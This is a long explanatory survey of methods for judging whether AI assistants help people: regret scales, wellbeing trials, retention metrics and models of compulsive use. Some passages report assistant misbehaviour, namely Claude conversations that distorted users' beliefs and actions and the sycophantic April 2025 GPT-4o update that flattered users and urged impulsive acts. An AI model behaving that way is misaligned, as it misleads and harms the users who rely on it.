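Brehaut and colleagues found that people answered the five items consistently. Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 when answers to related items rise and fall together, was between 0.81 and 0.92. People with more regret were less satisfied with their decision (correlations of −0.40 to −0.60), but regret was only weakly correlated with quality of life (−0.25 to −0.27). A regret score is therefore a poor substitute for asking people about their quality of life.

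Alpha does not measure whether people would give the same answers on another day. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Psychometric Evaluation of the Chinese Version of the Decision Regret Scale* and found an intraclass correlation of 0.71, which they considered acceptable. The scale also seems to work outside medicine. Diotaiuti, Valente and colleagues (2022), in *The use of the Decision Regret Scale in non-clinical contexts*, found good consistency among 2,534 Italian students who answered about everyday decisions. But researchers should recalculate alpha in each new study, since it was just 0.401 in *Decision‐Making Readiness and Its Influencing Factors Among Lung Cancer Patients Receiving Chemotherapy*.

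The scale is free and, according to *Critical Synthesis Package*, usually takes less than a minute to complete. However, many people score at or near zero, which is a problem for researchers. Becerra-Perez, Menear and colleagues (2016), in *More primary care patients regret health decisions if they experienced decisional conflict*, gave the scale to 258 Canadian patients two weeks after they had seen a family doctor. Of these patients, 43 percent scored 0, 45 percent scored 5 to 25, and 12 percent scored 30 or more. The mean was 11.7 and the median 5. Some groups report much more regret, as *People Living with Chronic Pain Experience a High Prevalence of Decision Regret* describes. There is no agreed score at which regret becomes serious.

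When scores are already this low, an assistant has little room to improve them. The standard deviation in the Canadian study was 15.1. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of d points between two groups, a trial with similar scores would need about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 15.1² / d²

people in each group. That is about 140 people for a difference of 5 points, which would cut average regret by more than 40 percent, and about 890 for a difference of 2 points.

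The Canadian study also suggests that an assistant could lower regret without improving anyone's choice. Before leaving the clinic, patients answered questions about how uncertain, uninformed or unsupported they felt about the decision. Among those who scored high on this "decisional conflict", 22 percent later had moderate to strong regret, compared with 9 percent of the others. The study was observational, so it can't show that uncertainty caused the regret. But if it did, an assistant that made people feel sure of a bad choice could reduce their regret, at least until the consequences became obvious.

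### Approval and regret in conversations with Claude

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of regret in real conversations with Claude. They studied three ways an assistant could lead a user astray, which Anthropic illustrates with a person deciding whether to quit a job. Claude might distort her beliefs by giving her false ideas about what other work would suit her. It might distort her value judgments by leading her to put job titles or pay ahead of the creative work she cares about. Or it might write a cover letter that misses her real motives and that she sends unchanged, which the paper calls action distortion.

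The researchers used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Severe potential for any of these distortions was rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The researchers also looked for signs that a distortion had actually occurred. They found them for beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations and for actions in 0.018 percent, but found none for value judgments.

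To see what users thought of such conversations, Sharma and colleagues analyzed a separate set of 563,612 conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Overall, 79.8 percent of the ratings were thumbs-up. The share was higher for conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, whatever the kind of distortion. It was well below average when users appeared to have adopted distorted value judgments or acted on Claude's scripts. In the December conversations, some users had sent messages drafted by Claude to romantic partners or relatives, then said that the words didn't feel like their own and that they should have trusted their intuition.

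Users who appeared to have adopted false beliefs were the exception, because they still gave more thumbs-up ratings than average. Some had ended relationships or confronted people they believed were conspiring against them. The consequences included financial losses and legal trouble, yet most of these users kept their false beliefs and expressed no regret.

Part of this contrast comes from how the researchers identified the cases. They treated expressions of regret or resentment as among the main signs that a user had acted against her own values, and someone who has just expressed regret about following Claude's advice is unlikely to give a thumbs-up. They might not have counted a user who followed a script and was pleased with the result. Their signs of false belief included remarks that Claude had opened the user's eyes. The ratings therefore can't show how often people regret acting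 on Claude's advice.

People can be harmed without regretting it, because regret requires learning what went wrong. Someone who sends a clumsy message to an ex-partner may learn of the mistake from an angry reply within minutes, but someone who believes that her family is plotting against her may take their denials as further proof. The human shoppers in the experiment by Liang and colleagues could regret a bad purchase only because they had learned that it did not meet their requirement. When users have not been told how things turned out, a low regret score may mean that the advice was good or that they have not yet discovered it was bad.

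The thumbs data is also limited because users choose whether to rate a conversation, and they may be more likely to do so when it went especially well or badly. Each rating covers the whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful answer. Thumbs-up ratings rose from 75.7 percent in October 2024 to 83.7 percent a year later, and potential for distortion also became more common. Both changes could partly reflect a shift in who was leaving ratings.

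Looking at one conversation at a time also misses later regret. If by spring the woman regrets her move, she has little reason to return to the autumn conversation and say so. Sharma and colleagues think they probably undercounted actual distortion for this reason. But their classifiers also made mistakes, and the researchers present their results as broad patterns, not precise estimates.

### Regret after following or rejecting advice

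Even when people learn the result, their regret may not show whether the advice was good. In Stachowicz and Idzikowska's experiment, 212 people imagined buying airline tickets, a winter jacket and stocks, with advice from either an AI or a human expert. Half of the groups imagined following advice that proved wrong, and the other half imagined rejecting advice that proved right. In every group, the result was bad and participants knew that the other choice would have been better.

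The researchers measured regret and disappointment with a different questionnaire from the Decision Regret Scale. These are the average scores on a scale from 1 to 5:

| | Regret | Disappointment |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice from an AI | 4.10 | 3.47 |
| Followed wrong advice from an expert | 3.96 | 3.71 |
| Rejected correct advice from an AI | 3.93 | 3.54 |
| Rejected correct advice from an expert | 4.07 | 3.28 |

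Neither the source of the advice nor the decision to follow it had a clear overall effect on regret. The clearest difference was that people were more disappointed with the human expert's advice when they had followed it.

Researchers cannot tell from regret scores alone whether an assistant misled a user or the user ignored good advice. Studies of AI advice should therefore record what the assistant recommended and whether the user did it. If a user rejected the advice and later regrets doing so, the regret suggests that the advice was good.

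The scores were not very reliable, which could have hidden real differences. Each emotion was measured with just two questions, and alpha ranged from 0.259 to 0.507. The participants were mostly young adults recruited through social media. Someone who has actually lost 35 percent of an investment may also feel quite differently about the adviser.

### How much more valuable AI makes people's work

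People face the same imagined comparison when they report a benefit. From February to April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and founders, about how AI had changed their work. It asked about value in three ways:

- how many months it would have taken them without AI to produce work as valuable as last month's;
- how many copies of themselves without AI their team would need to replace them;
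- what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI.

The workers' median estimates were that AI made their work between 1.4 and 2 times as valuable. When METR asked about speed instead, the median estimate was 3 times. METR had expected the speed figure to be higher because workers using AI shift toward less valuable tasks. A developer who advertised the speed figure as the benefit would report a much larger gain from the same workers than one who used the value figures.

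METR found a meaningful gap even between the answers to two questions about value that should have been consistent. Someone who says that last month's work would have taken two months without AI should also say that she would have produced about half as much value in one month without it.

METR had other reasons to doubt the reported gains. Developers in its 2025 trial believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. METR's own staff, who knew about that result, reported smaller gains than any other group in the survey, though their work may have been different. METR also looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could examine public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may have had unusual views about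 AI.

METR still thinks average gains this large are possible, and surveys can reach many more people than a trial can. But consistent answers are not enough to show that a gain is real. The median survey respondent put the gain in value at 1.3 times when asked to look back at March 2025. METR notes that this roughly matches what developers in its trial believed at about that time. The agreement between these two different groups is not evidence that either was right, because the trial measured a slowdown.

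### Adaptation, self-justification, memory and blame

Several things can change a person's report between the decision and the interview. The most serious affect people with the assistant differently from people without it.

People get used to their circumstances. After a year in the new city, the woman may no longer mind her long commute. If so, her satisfaction is genuine, but a single question at the end of the year will miss the months when the commute made her miserable. Regret can also grow over time, as it did in other research mentioned in *Prevalence of long-term decision regret and associated risk factors*, a study of people who had made decisions for patients in intensive care.

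She also has reason to defend her choice, because she persuaded her partner to move and it would be painful to admit that this was a mistake. Three of the five statements in the Decision Regret Scale concern whether the decision was right, wise or worth repeating, so she can defend her judgment through her answers. The assistant may have made this easier by giving her a clear list of reasons for going, which she can repeat whenever she has doubts. Someone who decided without the assistant may have no such list, and the difference in their regret would then partly reflect the assistant's influence on how she justifies the move.

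Memory adds further errors. To say whether the assistant helped, she has to remember what she wanted, what she expected and which way she was leaning before she asked. She can easily underrate its help by believing afterwards that she had always meant to go, or overrate it by believing that its advice decided everything. Researchers could ask her what the assistant recommended and check her answer against the transcript. The transcript won't show what she was thinking, so it is better to record her intentions before the conversation starts.

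Blame can raise or lower regret scores, because regret depends partly on feeling responsible. A user whose decision turns out badly might blame the assistant and feel less regret than someone who made the same mistake alone. Bad advice could then appear to reduce regret. But Stachowicz and Idzikowska cite research by Aschauer and colleagues suggesting that managers are less inclined to share responsibility with an algorithm than with a human adviser. If the same is true of other people, then in a trial comparing an assistant with a human career adviser, the assistant's users might report more regret even if both groups had chosen equally well.

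### When to ask, what to ask and what to show

Researchers should wait until people can judge the effects of the decision, as the PhenX Toolkit advises. For a jacket purchase, that may be the first cold week. For a move to another city, researchers might ask after one month, six months and a year, since a single interview can't show whether regret is growing or fading. They should question people who used the assistant and those who didn't on the same schedule. If one group answers after one month and the other after six, any difference between them may be due to the timing rather than the assistant.

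The questions should name one decision, such as accepting the job. According to the PhenX Toolkit, the Decision Regret Scale is a poor fit for continuing processes, so it would not suit a question about a year of conversations with an assistant. Researchers may insert the name of the decision, but Ottawa Hospital Research Institute's *Decision Regret Scale* page does not allow other changes to the wording. If only one group's introduction mentions the assistant, it may remind that group how well advised they felt.

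It helps to ask separately about the result, the choice and the adviser, because a single question about satisfaction would blend the answers. The woman might be unhappy in her job, believe that accepting it was sensible given what she knew, and blame the assistant for not mentioning the company's debts. METR also recommends asking managers how much AI has increased the value of their employees' work, because managers might give less biased answers than the employees.

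Researchers can replace part of the imagined comparison with facts by telling people about the option they gave up. They can show someone who bought an airline ticket what the same seat cost on other days. They can't show someone who left a job how her life would have gone had she stayed, but they could tell her whether her former department had layoffs or pay raises. The information should come from a source other than the assistant, and both groups should get it. It should also include ways the other option turned out worse, since people tend to imagine how things could have gone better.

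Giving a person information about the alternative can create regret she wouldn't otherwise have felt. That matters little for a jacket she can still return, but much more for a medical treatment or a move she can't undo. In those cases, researchers should ask beforehand whether she wants to know. They can also measure her regret before and after showing her the information. The first score records how she feels about the life she has, and the change between the scores shows how much of her contentment depended on not knowing about the alternative.

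## Wellbeing scales in longitudinal trials

People answering a wellbeing scale report how they have been feeling, so a woman who moved for a job would not have to judge her choice or imagine the life she gave up. In a longitudinal trial, researchers ask people in randomly assigned groups the same questions before the assistance and again weeks or months later.

### What the questionnaires ask

The WHO-5, one of the most widely used scales, has five statements about feeling cheerful, calm and active, waking up rested, and having a daily life full of interesting things. People rate how often each statement was true over the last two weeks, from 0 (at no time) to 5 (all of the time). Under the scoring rules from WHO (2024), researchers add up the ratings and multiply the total by 4. If the woman answers 3, 2, 3, 2 and 3, her total is 13 and her score is 52 out of 100.

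Many trials of AI add short questionnaires about depression (the PHQ-2), anxiety (the GAD-2) and loneliness (for instance the ULS-8):

| Questionnaire | What it covers | Score | Usual cut-off | Change that matters for one person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHO-5 | Mood, calm, energy, rest and interest | 0 to 100, higher is better | Below 50 | 10 points |
| PHQ-2 | Low mood and loss of interest | 0 to 6, higher is worse | 3 or more | 2 points |
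| GAD-2 | Nervousness and uncontrollable worry | 0 to 6, higher is worse | 3 or more | 2 points |
| ULS-8 | Feeling isolated, left out or without companions | Average of 1 to 4, higher is lonelier | No standard one | No agreed figure |

A score past the cut-off is a reason for further assessment, not a diagnosis. Someone can cross the PHQ-2 cut-off by changing one answer by one step, so researchers often also count the people whose scores rise by at least 2 points.

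The 10-point threshold for a meaningful change on the WHO-5, which appears in *A New Mental Health Mobile App for Well-Being and Stress Reduction*, applies to one person's score. A trial's average effect can be much smaller and still matter. If one person in ten gains 10 points and nobody else changes, the average gain is 1 point.

### Twenty minutes of advice from GPT-4o

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, tested whether one conversation about a personal problem leaves people better off. Most of the researchers worked at the UK government's AI Security Institute. In July 2025 they recruited 2,302 adults broadly representative of the UK population. Each person chose a topic (health, careers or relationships), answered 16 questions about it, and talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes.

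The researchers randomly assigned people to one of nine versions of the chatbot. Eight of them gave advice, and these differed in three ways:

- whether its instructions emphasized safety;
- whether they asked for specific steps or general advice;
- whether it could see the person's details and questionnaire answers.

Combining three two-way choices gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions. This factorial design lets researchers test all three features at once, because about half of the people who got advice had each feature. The ninth group, the control, chatted about a hobby or interest.

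Participants filled in ten questionnaires, including the WHO-5, PHQ-2 and GAD-2, before the conversation, right after it, and two to three weeks later. The researchers combined the answers into one wellbeing score. About 95 percent of participants came back for the follow-up, which paid £18 an hour, compared with £12 for the first session.

At follow-up, 75.6 percent of the people who had received personal advice said they had followed it. The control group talked with the chatbot about hobbies, but it gave them suggestions too, and 59.5 percent said they had followed them. People followed high-stakes advice about as often as low-stakes advice.

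Right after the conversation, the advice group's change in wellbeing was 0.09 points lower than the control group's (95 percent interval −0.15 to −0.03). One point on this type of score is usually close to one standard deviation. By the follow-up, the difference was −0.02 (−0.07 to 0.04), which is compatible with no difference.

Luettgau and colleagues think the early gap arose because talking about hobbies cheered people up for a while, so it does not mean that advice made people unhappy. The immediate scores are also hard to interpret because a 20-minute conversation can't change how someone slept over the previous two weeks. It can only change how they remember their sleep, or how they answer the questions about their current mood. The follow-up is a better test because it asks about two weeks that came after the conversation.

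When the chatbot had personal details, people followed its advice slightly more often (77.7 percent compared with 73.6 percent) and scored 0.05 higher at follow-up, but they did no better than people who had talked about hobbies.

Because an average can hide large gains and losses, Luettgau and colleagues also counted how many people's PHQ-2 or GAD-2 scores worsened past the cut-off or by at least 2 points. About 6 to 8 percent did, at similar rates in every group. Without a control group, a critic could have blamed the chatbot for all of these cases. The trial is weaker evidence of the harm an ordinary chatbot might do, because a filter replaced potentially harmful messages before anyone saw them.

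### Why followers felt better

People who followed the chatbot's personal advice gained 0.11 more by the follow-up than people who received such advice and didn't follow it. The advice may not have caused this difference, because people decided for themselves whether to follow it. Someone who is ready to change her life may be more likely to act on advice and also more likely to feel better two weeks later, even without the advice. Someone whose mood lifts for another reason may find the energy to do what the chatbot suggested. And people who want to please the researchers may report both that they followed the advice and that they feel well.

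In the control group, people who followed suggestions about their hobbies gained 0.17 more than people who didn't, so whatever explains the followers' gains was not specific to advice about personal problems. Followers in both groups also rated the advice about one point higher than non-followers did, on a five-point scale, when asked if it had made them feel better.

The result also doesn't show that following the advice was useless. Most of the control group followed some advice too, so being assigned to personal advice raised the share of people who followed advice by only 16 percentage points. Even if following advice raised wellbeing by 0.11, the advice group's average would be only 0.16 × 0.11, or about 0.02, higher than the control group's, and the trial was too small to detect that difference.

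### Compared with a waiting list, another chatbot or a person

Luettgau and colleagues compared personal advice with hobby chats to test whether advice does more for people than a pleasant conversation with the same chatbot. This comparison can't detect any benefit of chatting in general, because that benefit would appear in both groups. Researchers who want to know whether people are better off having a chatbot at all need a group without one.

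*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of Flourish, an app whose chatbot talks with users about their mood and suggests activities such as keeping a journal or paying someone a compliment. Over six weeks in fall 2024, the trial followed 486 students at three American colleges, comparing those who had the app with those on a waiting list for it. By week six, students with the app reported more positive feelings, with a standardized effect size of 0.33. They also did better on measures of loneliness, belonging, resilience, mindfulness and overall flourishing. The app had no clear effect on negative feelings, depression, anxiety or stress.

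Part of the benefit came from a decline among students on the waiting list, whose mindfulness fell during the semester while app users' mindfulness held steady. Loneliness fell in both groups, so a study of app users alone would have overstated the app's effect on loneliness.

The evidence is weaker than the long list of benefits suggests. The researchers tested about a dozen outcomes, and the main results had p-values between 0.02 and 0.05. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the app had no effect. A strict correction for twelve tests would require p-values below about 0.004, and none of the differences in trend between the groups would meet that threshold. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish, and a third holds shares in it.

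*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports a four-week trial in which MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. Loneliness fell slightly overall, but Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain this, since the trial had no group without a chatbot.

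The trial is more informative about the differences between versions. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than people who chose their own, and voice users ended up slightly less lonely than text users. However, the analysis adjusted for how long people talked each day, which depended on the version they had, so these are not pure randomized comparisons. People who used ChatGPT more were also lonelier at the end, but the trial did not randomly assign how much people used it. Studies of platform data have the same limitation.

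*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) shows how a second comparison can change the meaning of a result. In the study, 2,028 UK adults talked with a version of Llama 3.1 every weekday for four weeks, about either emotional topics or politics. Emotional health ended up 0.06 standard deviations lower in the group that discussed emotions than in the group that discussed politics. Compared with people in a separate study who had talked with the AI only once, a month earlier, the emotions group was no worse off and the politics group was slightly better off. This suggests that the gap reflects a small benefit from discussing politics rather than harm from discussing emotions. The second comparison is less reliable, though, because the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two studies.

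The study also supports measuring wellbeing separately from immediate approval. People found versions of the AI that acted like a friend more engaging and felt better right after talking with them, but after a month these versions had produced no detectable gain in emotional or social health.

A purpose-built product may work better than nothing but no better than a general assistant. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) gave 185 adults a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or only the questionnaires. Both chatbots reduced depression compared with questionnaires alone, but they found no significant advantage for the therapy chatbot over ChatGPT and no significant effect of either on wellbeing.

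Comparing a chatbot with a person sets a higher standard. *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (UBC, 2026) describes a trial in which 296 new students at the university each texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive chatbot or wrote one sentence in a journal every day for two weeks. Only the students who texted a person became less lonely. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) notes that these students had already met their partners briefly in person, and that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations. It also cites earlier research in which an AI companion relieved loneliness more than journaling did, and about as much as a human stranger did.

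One trial with two comparison groups shows how much the choice can matter. Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators*, randomly assigned 977 distressed Israeli students to an AI mental health app called Kai, weekly group therapy or a waiting list for 12 weeks. These are their average WHO-5 scores:

| | Before | After 12 weeks | Three months later |
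|---|---|---|---|
| AI app | 54.9 | 61.4 | 61.0 |
| Group therapy | 52.4 | 53.1 | 53.0 |
| Waiting list | 53.0 | 50.4 | 49.3 |

App users gained 6.5 points over the 12 weeks. After adjusting for age and gender, Shoshani and colleagues estimated the app's advantage at 5.6 points over group therapy and 8.9 over the waiting list. All three numbers describe the same app and users but use different comparisons. Group therapy was a fairly weak comparison, since it reduced anxiety no more than the waiting list did.

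An average across trials with different comparison groups is hard to interpret. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion* that earlier reviews have often mixed such trials.

### Six months with a mental health app

In *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care*, Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez (2026) followed people for longer than most trials do. They recruited 1,964 Mexican women with at least mild psychological distress and gave half of them Mindsurf, an app that combines an AI chatbot with guided exercises. The others got it six months later.

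Women with the app improved in mental health by about 0.30 standard deviations after one and two months and 0.25 after six, compared with women still waiting for it. Averaged over the three surveys, 50 percent of the women with the app had at least moderate depression, compared with 62 percent of those waiting. Economists and mental health experts had predicted much smaller effects of 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations in the first two months.

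The benefit lasted even though most women stopped using the app. In the first week 82 percent used it, but by week 26 about 10 percent did. Randomly extending some women's access from three months to six increased use by 39 percent but did not improve mental health further. Angelucci and colleagues suggest that the women learned habits early on, such as better sleep routines, and kept them up.

This is compatible with the null result from the UK. The Mexican women were distressed, wanted help, and used a mental health app for about four hours in total, and their comparison group had no app. The UK participants came from the general population and had one 20-minute conversation with a general-purpose model.

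### Expectations and dropout

Participants in an app trial know whether they have the app. Those who have it may report feeling better because they expect to, or because they think the researchers want them to. Those on a waiting list may feel disappointed, or put off dealing with their problems until their turn comes. All of this can widen the gap between the groups in I, the direct influence on the report in the equation M = aY + bI + error. Cachia and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out. The problem was smaller for Luettgau and colleagues because all their participants talked to the same model.

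Angelucci and colleagues tested for it in four ways:

- They looked at outcomes that are harder to exaggerate. Women with the app slept about ten minutes longer, calculated from the times they said they went to bed and got up. They also reacted faster on a computer task, but only in the first month.
- Effects were no larger among women who were more inclined to give socially acceptable answers.
- Women with the app didn't value taking part in the study more than the others did.
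- In an extra experiment, the researchers told a random subset of women what the study hoped to find. This did not increase the measured effect.

Together these checks make it unlikely that women were simply trying to please the researchers, but they can't rule out a placebo effect. An improvement from a placebo effect would be real, though a much simpler app might produce it too. A comparison with a sham app would help show how much of the benefit came from Mindsurf's content.

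Dropout can make an ineffective app appear beneficial. Suppose the average WHO-5 score is 50 with or without the app. If the fifth of app users who feel worst, with an average score of 30, drop out and skip the final survey, the remaining users will average (50 − 0.2 × 30)/0.8 = 55, and the app will seem to have raised scores by 5 points.

The risk usually grows with the length of the study. Angelucci and colleagues got survey answers from 95 percent of women after one month and 82 percent after six. Shoshani and colleagues got answers from 64 percent of participants three months after their program ended. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), an observational study of people who used the companion service Character.AI, got answers from only 37 percent after about a year.

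Equal dropout in both groups is reassuring but doesn't prove that the same kinds of people left. When dropout is unequal, researchers can calculate how much it could change the estimated effect. In the Mexican trial, women with the app were 9 percentage points less likely to answer weekly messages about their mood, so Angelucci and colleagues used Lee bounds. This method removes the surplus respondents from the group that replied more often, assuming first that they were the happiest and then that they were the least happy. The true effect for people who would reply in either group should lie between the two results, provided that the app never made anyone more likely to reply.

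### How small an effect a trial can detect

By the same formula as for regret scores, a trial needs about 175 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, but about 6,270 for a difference of 0.05. Angelucci and colleagues paid each woman $15. At that rate, paying participants in the larger trial would cost almost $190,000.

An average effect of 0.05 standard deviations could be a large benefit for a product with hundreds of millions of users. An assistant could produce that average by raising the wellbeing of one user in ten by half a standard deviation and leaving the others' unchanged. On the WHO-5, the average effect would be about 0.7 points if scores varied as much as they did among the Israeli students.

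Measuring wellbeing beforehand makes a trial more sensitive, because researchers can adjust for differences that already existed. If scores before and after have a correlation of r, this adjustment multiplies the required sample size by about 1 − r². With r = 0.7, the sample size falls from 6,270 people to about 3,200, and with r = 0.9 to about 1,190. Combining many questionnaires into one score, as Luettgau and colleagues did, tends to raise r because errors in the separate scales partly cancel out.

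Luettgau and colleagues didn't calculate in advance how many people they needed. Only about one participant in nine was in the control group, which made the central comparison less precise than an even split. The width of their interval suggests that the trial had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.08. Its result rules out a large lasting advantage of personal advice over hobby chats in this population, but not an advantage of 0.03.

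The result also comes from one conversation with a version of GPT-4o released in May 2024. Current models are much more capable and may give better advice. Regular users also bring an assistant their problems as they arise, tell it what happened and ask again. Fang and Kirk and their colleagues studied a month of regular conversations, but they also used models from 2024. These trials don't show how much a year of advice from a current model would change people's wellbeing.

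### Is wellbeing a fair test of practical help?

Wellbeing scales are most justified when people bring an assistant problems that affect their whole lives. A task score might show that a user negotiated a higher salary, while the WHO-5 could show that she now sleeps badly and has lost interest in her daily life. The questions are the same whether users sought help with a job, their health or a partner, so researchers can compare very different kinds of help. The answers can also reflect benefits that the researchers did not anticipate. Developers should want to know if their assistant gives millions of people advice about their lives and those people feel no better for it.

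Much of what assistants do, however, is narrower than that. A person who gets help with a tax form may save $200 and an evening of work, but nobody would expect her to wake up more rested two weeks later. She has still benefited by her own standards, because she wanted the form done. Good advice can even lower a wellbeing score for a time, for example by persuading someone to have a painful conversation with her partner or study for a difficult exam. A null result on a general wellbeing scale is therefore weak evidence that this kind of help has no benefit.

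The UK trial falls between these cases. Its topics were personal, but many of the problems were modest and the help was brief. It had no group that spent 20 minutes with a human career adviser or counselor. If such a group had improved, that would suggest GPT-4o's advice was lacking. If it hadn't, the more likely explanation would be that a single conversation rarely changes general wellbeing, whoever gives the advice.

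For narrow practical help, the WHO-5 or PHQ-2 makes more sense as a check for unexpected harm, alongside a main measure more specific to the problem. A trial of advice about insomnia could record hours of sleep, and a trial of advice about a difficult boss could ask how people feel at work. These scores also depend on more than the advice, but a useful suggestion is much more likely to change them than to change how someone feels about life in general.

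## Retention and usage data from deployed assistants

A company that runs an assistant doesn't need to recruit participants or send out questionnaires to learn who comes back, because its servers already log every visit. Three measures summarize these logs:

- **30-day retention** is the share of new users who are still using the assistant 30 days after they started.
- **Return rate** is how often people come back, for instance the share of days on which they do.
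- **Time spent** is the total length of their sessions.

Suppose five people start using an assistant on the same day, which counts as day 0:

| What the person uses it for | Days used after day 0 | Last day used | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tax form | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| Planning a move | 2 | 6 | 40 |
| Spanish practice | 8 | 27 | 160 |
| Work emails | 12 | 30 | 120 |
| Company in the evening | 30 | 30 | 1,800 |

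Two of the five used the assistant on day 30, so 30-day retention is 40 percent. If the company counts everyone who used it between days 24 and 30, retention is 60 percent. The five people came back on 52 of a possible 150 days, a return rate of about 35 percent. They spent an average of 429 minutes with the assistant, but the median was 120 because one person accounted for 84 percent of the total. The person with the tax form may have gained the most, but her result is the worst for the company on every one of these measures.

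### The case for counting returns

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) points out that usage data costs a platform's owner nothing extra to collect and reflects natural behavior. It also covers people who would never answer a survey. People tend to drop tools that fail them, and someone deciding in July whether to keep using an assistant may already know how its advice in June turned out. *System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024) cites research suggesting that people stay longer on platforms they find more valuable.

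Companies can compare two versions of an assistant by randomly assigning users to them in an A/B test. If retention is around 40 percent, about 150,000 users per version are enough to detect a difference of half a percentage point, which is easy for a company with hundreds of millions of users. The test can't include a group without the assistant, because people can't return to a product they never had. Although the test can measure precisely which version brings people back more often, that doesn't make retention a valid measure of how much either version benefits them.

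### Sessions that run longer than people want

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) explains why behavior can be a poor guide to preferences. It gives the example of a party guest who finishes a bowl of potato chips while hoping that the host won't refill it. The paper models a person with an impulsive side and a considered side viewing a stream of posts or videos. The same reasoning could apply to a series of exchanges with an assistant.

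The model has four quantities:

- *v* is the average value of an item to the considered side, as long as it still wants more;
- *W* is the value of whatever else she could do with the time;
- *q* is the probability, after each item, that the considered side still wants more;
- *p* is the probability that an item makes the impulsive side continue automatically, which the paper calls "moreishness".

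On average, the considered side wants 1/(1 − q) items and gains v − W from each. The impulsive side then keeps her there for another p/(1 − p) items, each of which costs her W. So

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Let v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8. With no moreishness (p = 0), she looks at 5 items on average and gains 5 units of value. If p rises to 0.8, she looks at 9 items and gains only 1. She would also look at 9 items if p stayed at 0 and q rose to 8/9, but then she would gain 9. A company that sees only session length can't tell these two cases apart. If p keeps rising, the company sees her use grow steadily until p passes 5/6. She then stops coming, because she would lose value overall by visiting.

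Long sessions can be a misleading sign of benefit even when users aren't acting impulsively. Kleinberg and colleagues mention a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. An assistant that takes ten exchanges to give an answer that would fit in one has the same fault. Kleinberg and colleagues show that maximizing session length works well when moreishness (the impulsive pull to keep going) is low and all items have roughly equal value.

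Kleinberg and colleagues assume that a user's considered side decides whether to start a session and correctly predicts its value, including the time she will waste. Under that assumption, a visit is better evidence of benefit than a long session. They therefore suggest tracking the number of users as well as session length. If a change makes sessions longer but drives some people away, it has probably made the product more moreish. They also suggest adding breaks, because people who still want something will carry on afterward, while those who were continuing on impulse will often leave.

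### Inferring value from return visits

Agarwal and colleagues go further and try to estimate a platform's value to a user from the timing of her visits. They assume that each visit makes further visits more likely in two ways, through impulse and through usefulness, and that the pull of impulse fades faster. The rate of visits at any moment is

μ + Σ [α₁β₁e^(−β₁s) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂s)]

Here μ is the rate at which she would visit anyway, and the sum runs over her past visits, each a time *s* ago. On average, one visit directly triggers α₁ more visits through impulse and α₂ more through usefulness. These two effects fade at rates β₁ and β₂.

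An impulsive platform with α₁ = 0.4 and α₂ = 0.1 and a useful one with these values reversed would both get 2μ visits per unit of time in the long run, so a simple return rate can't distinguish them. But the timing of their visits would differ. With β₁ = 4 and β₂ = 1 per day, about 9 percent of the visits that a visit directly triggers on the impulsive platform come more than a day later, compared with 30 percent on the useful one.

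Agarwal and colleagues tested the method only on simulated users. With enough data, it separated impulse from usefulness, but its estimates became very poor when their effects faded at the same speed. The method also requires that what people see during a session doesn't depend on when they visited before, which would not hold for an assistant that remembers earlier conversations.

Both models fail when people return out of habit. Someone who opens an app automatically whenever she sits down on a bus has not considered whether the visit is worthwhile, so the visit is weak evidence of its value. If a habit lasts for months, the method of Agarwal and colleagues would misclassify it as usefulness, because the method treats the slower-fading pull as the useful one. Their paper states that it does not model long-term addictive behavior, and Kleinberg and colleagues leave habit formation to future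 work.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company had added a training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

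The new version did well on OpenAI's standard tests before the release, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. The company says such tests measure ratings, choices between answers and usage patterns. Some expert testers said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release. It chose to rely on the users' reactions, a decision it later called "the wrong call". Within two days of completing the release, it concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and on April 28 it began restoring the earlier version.

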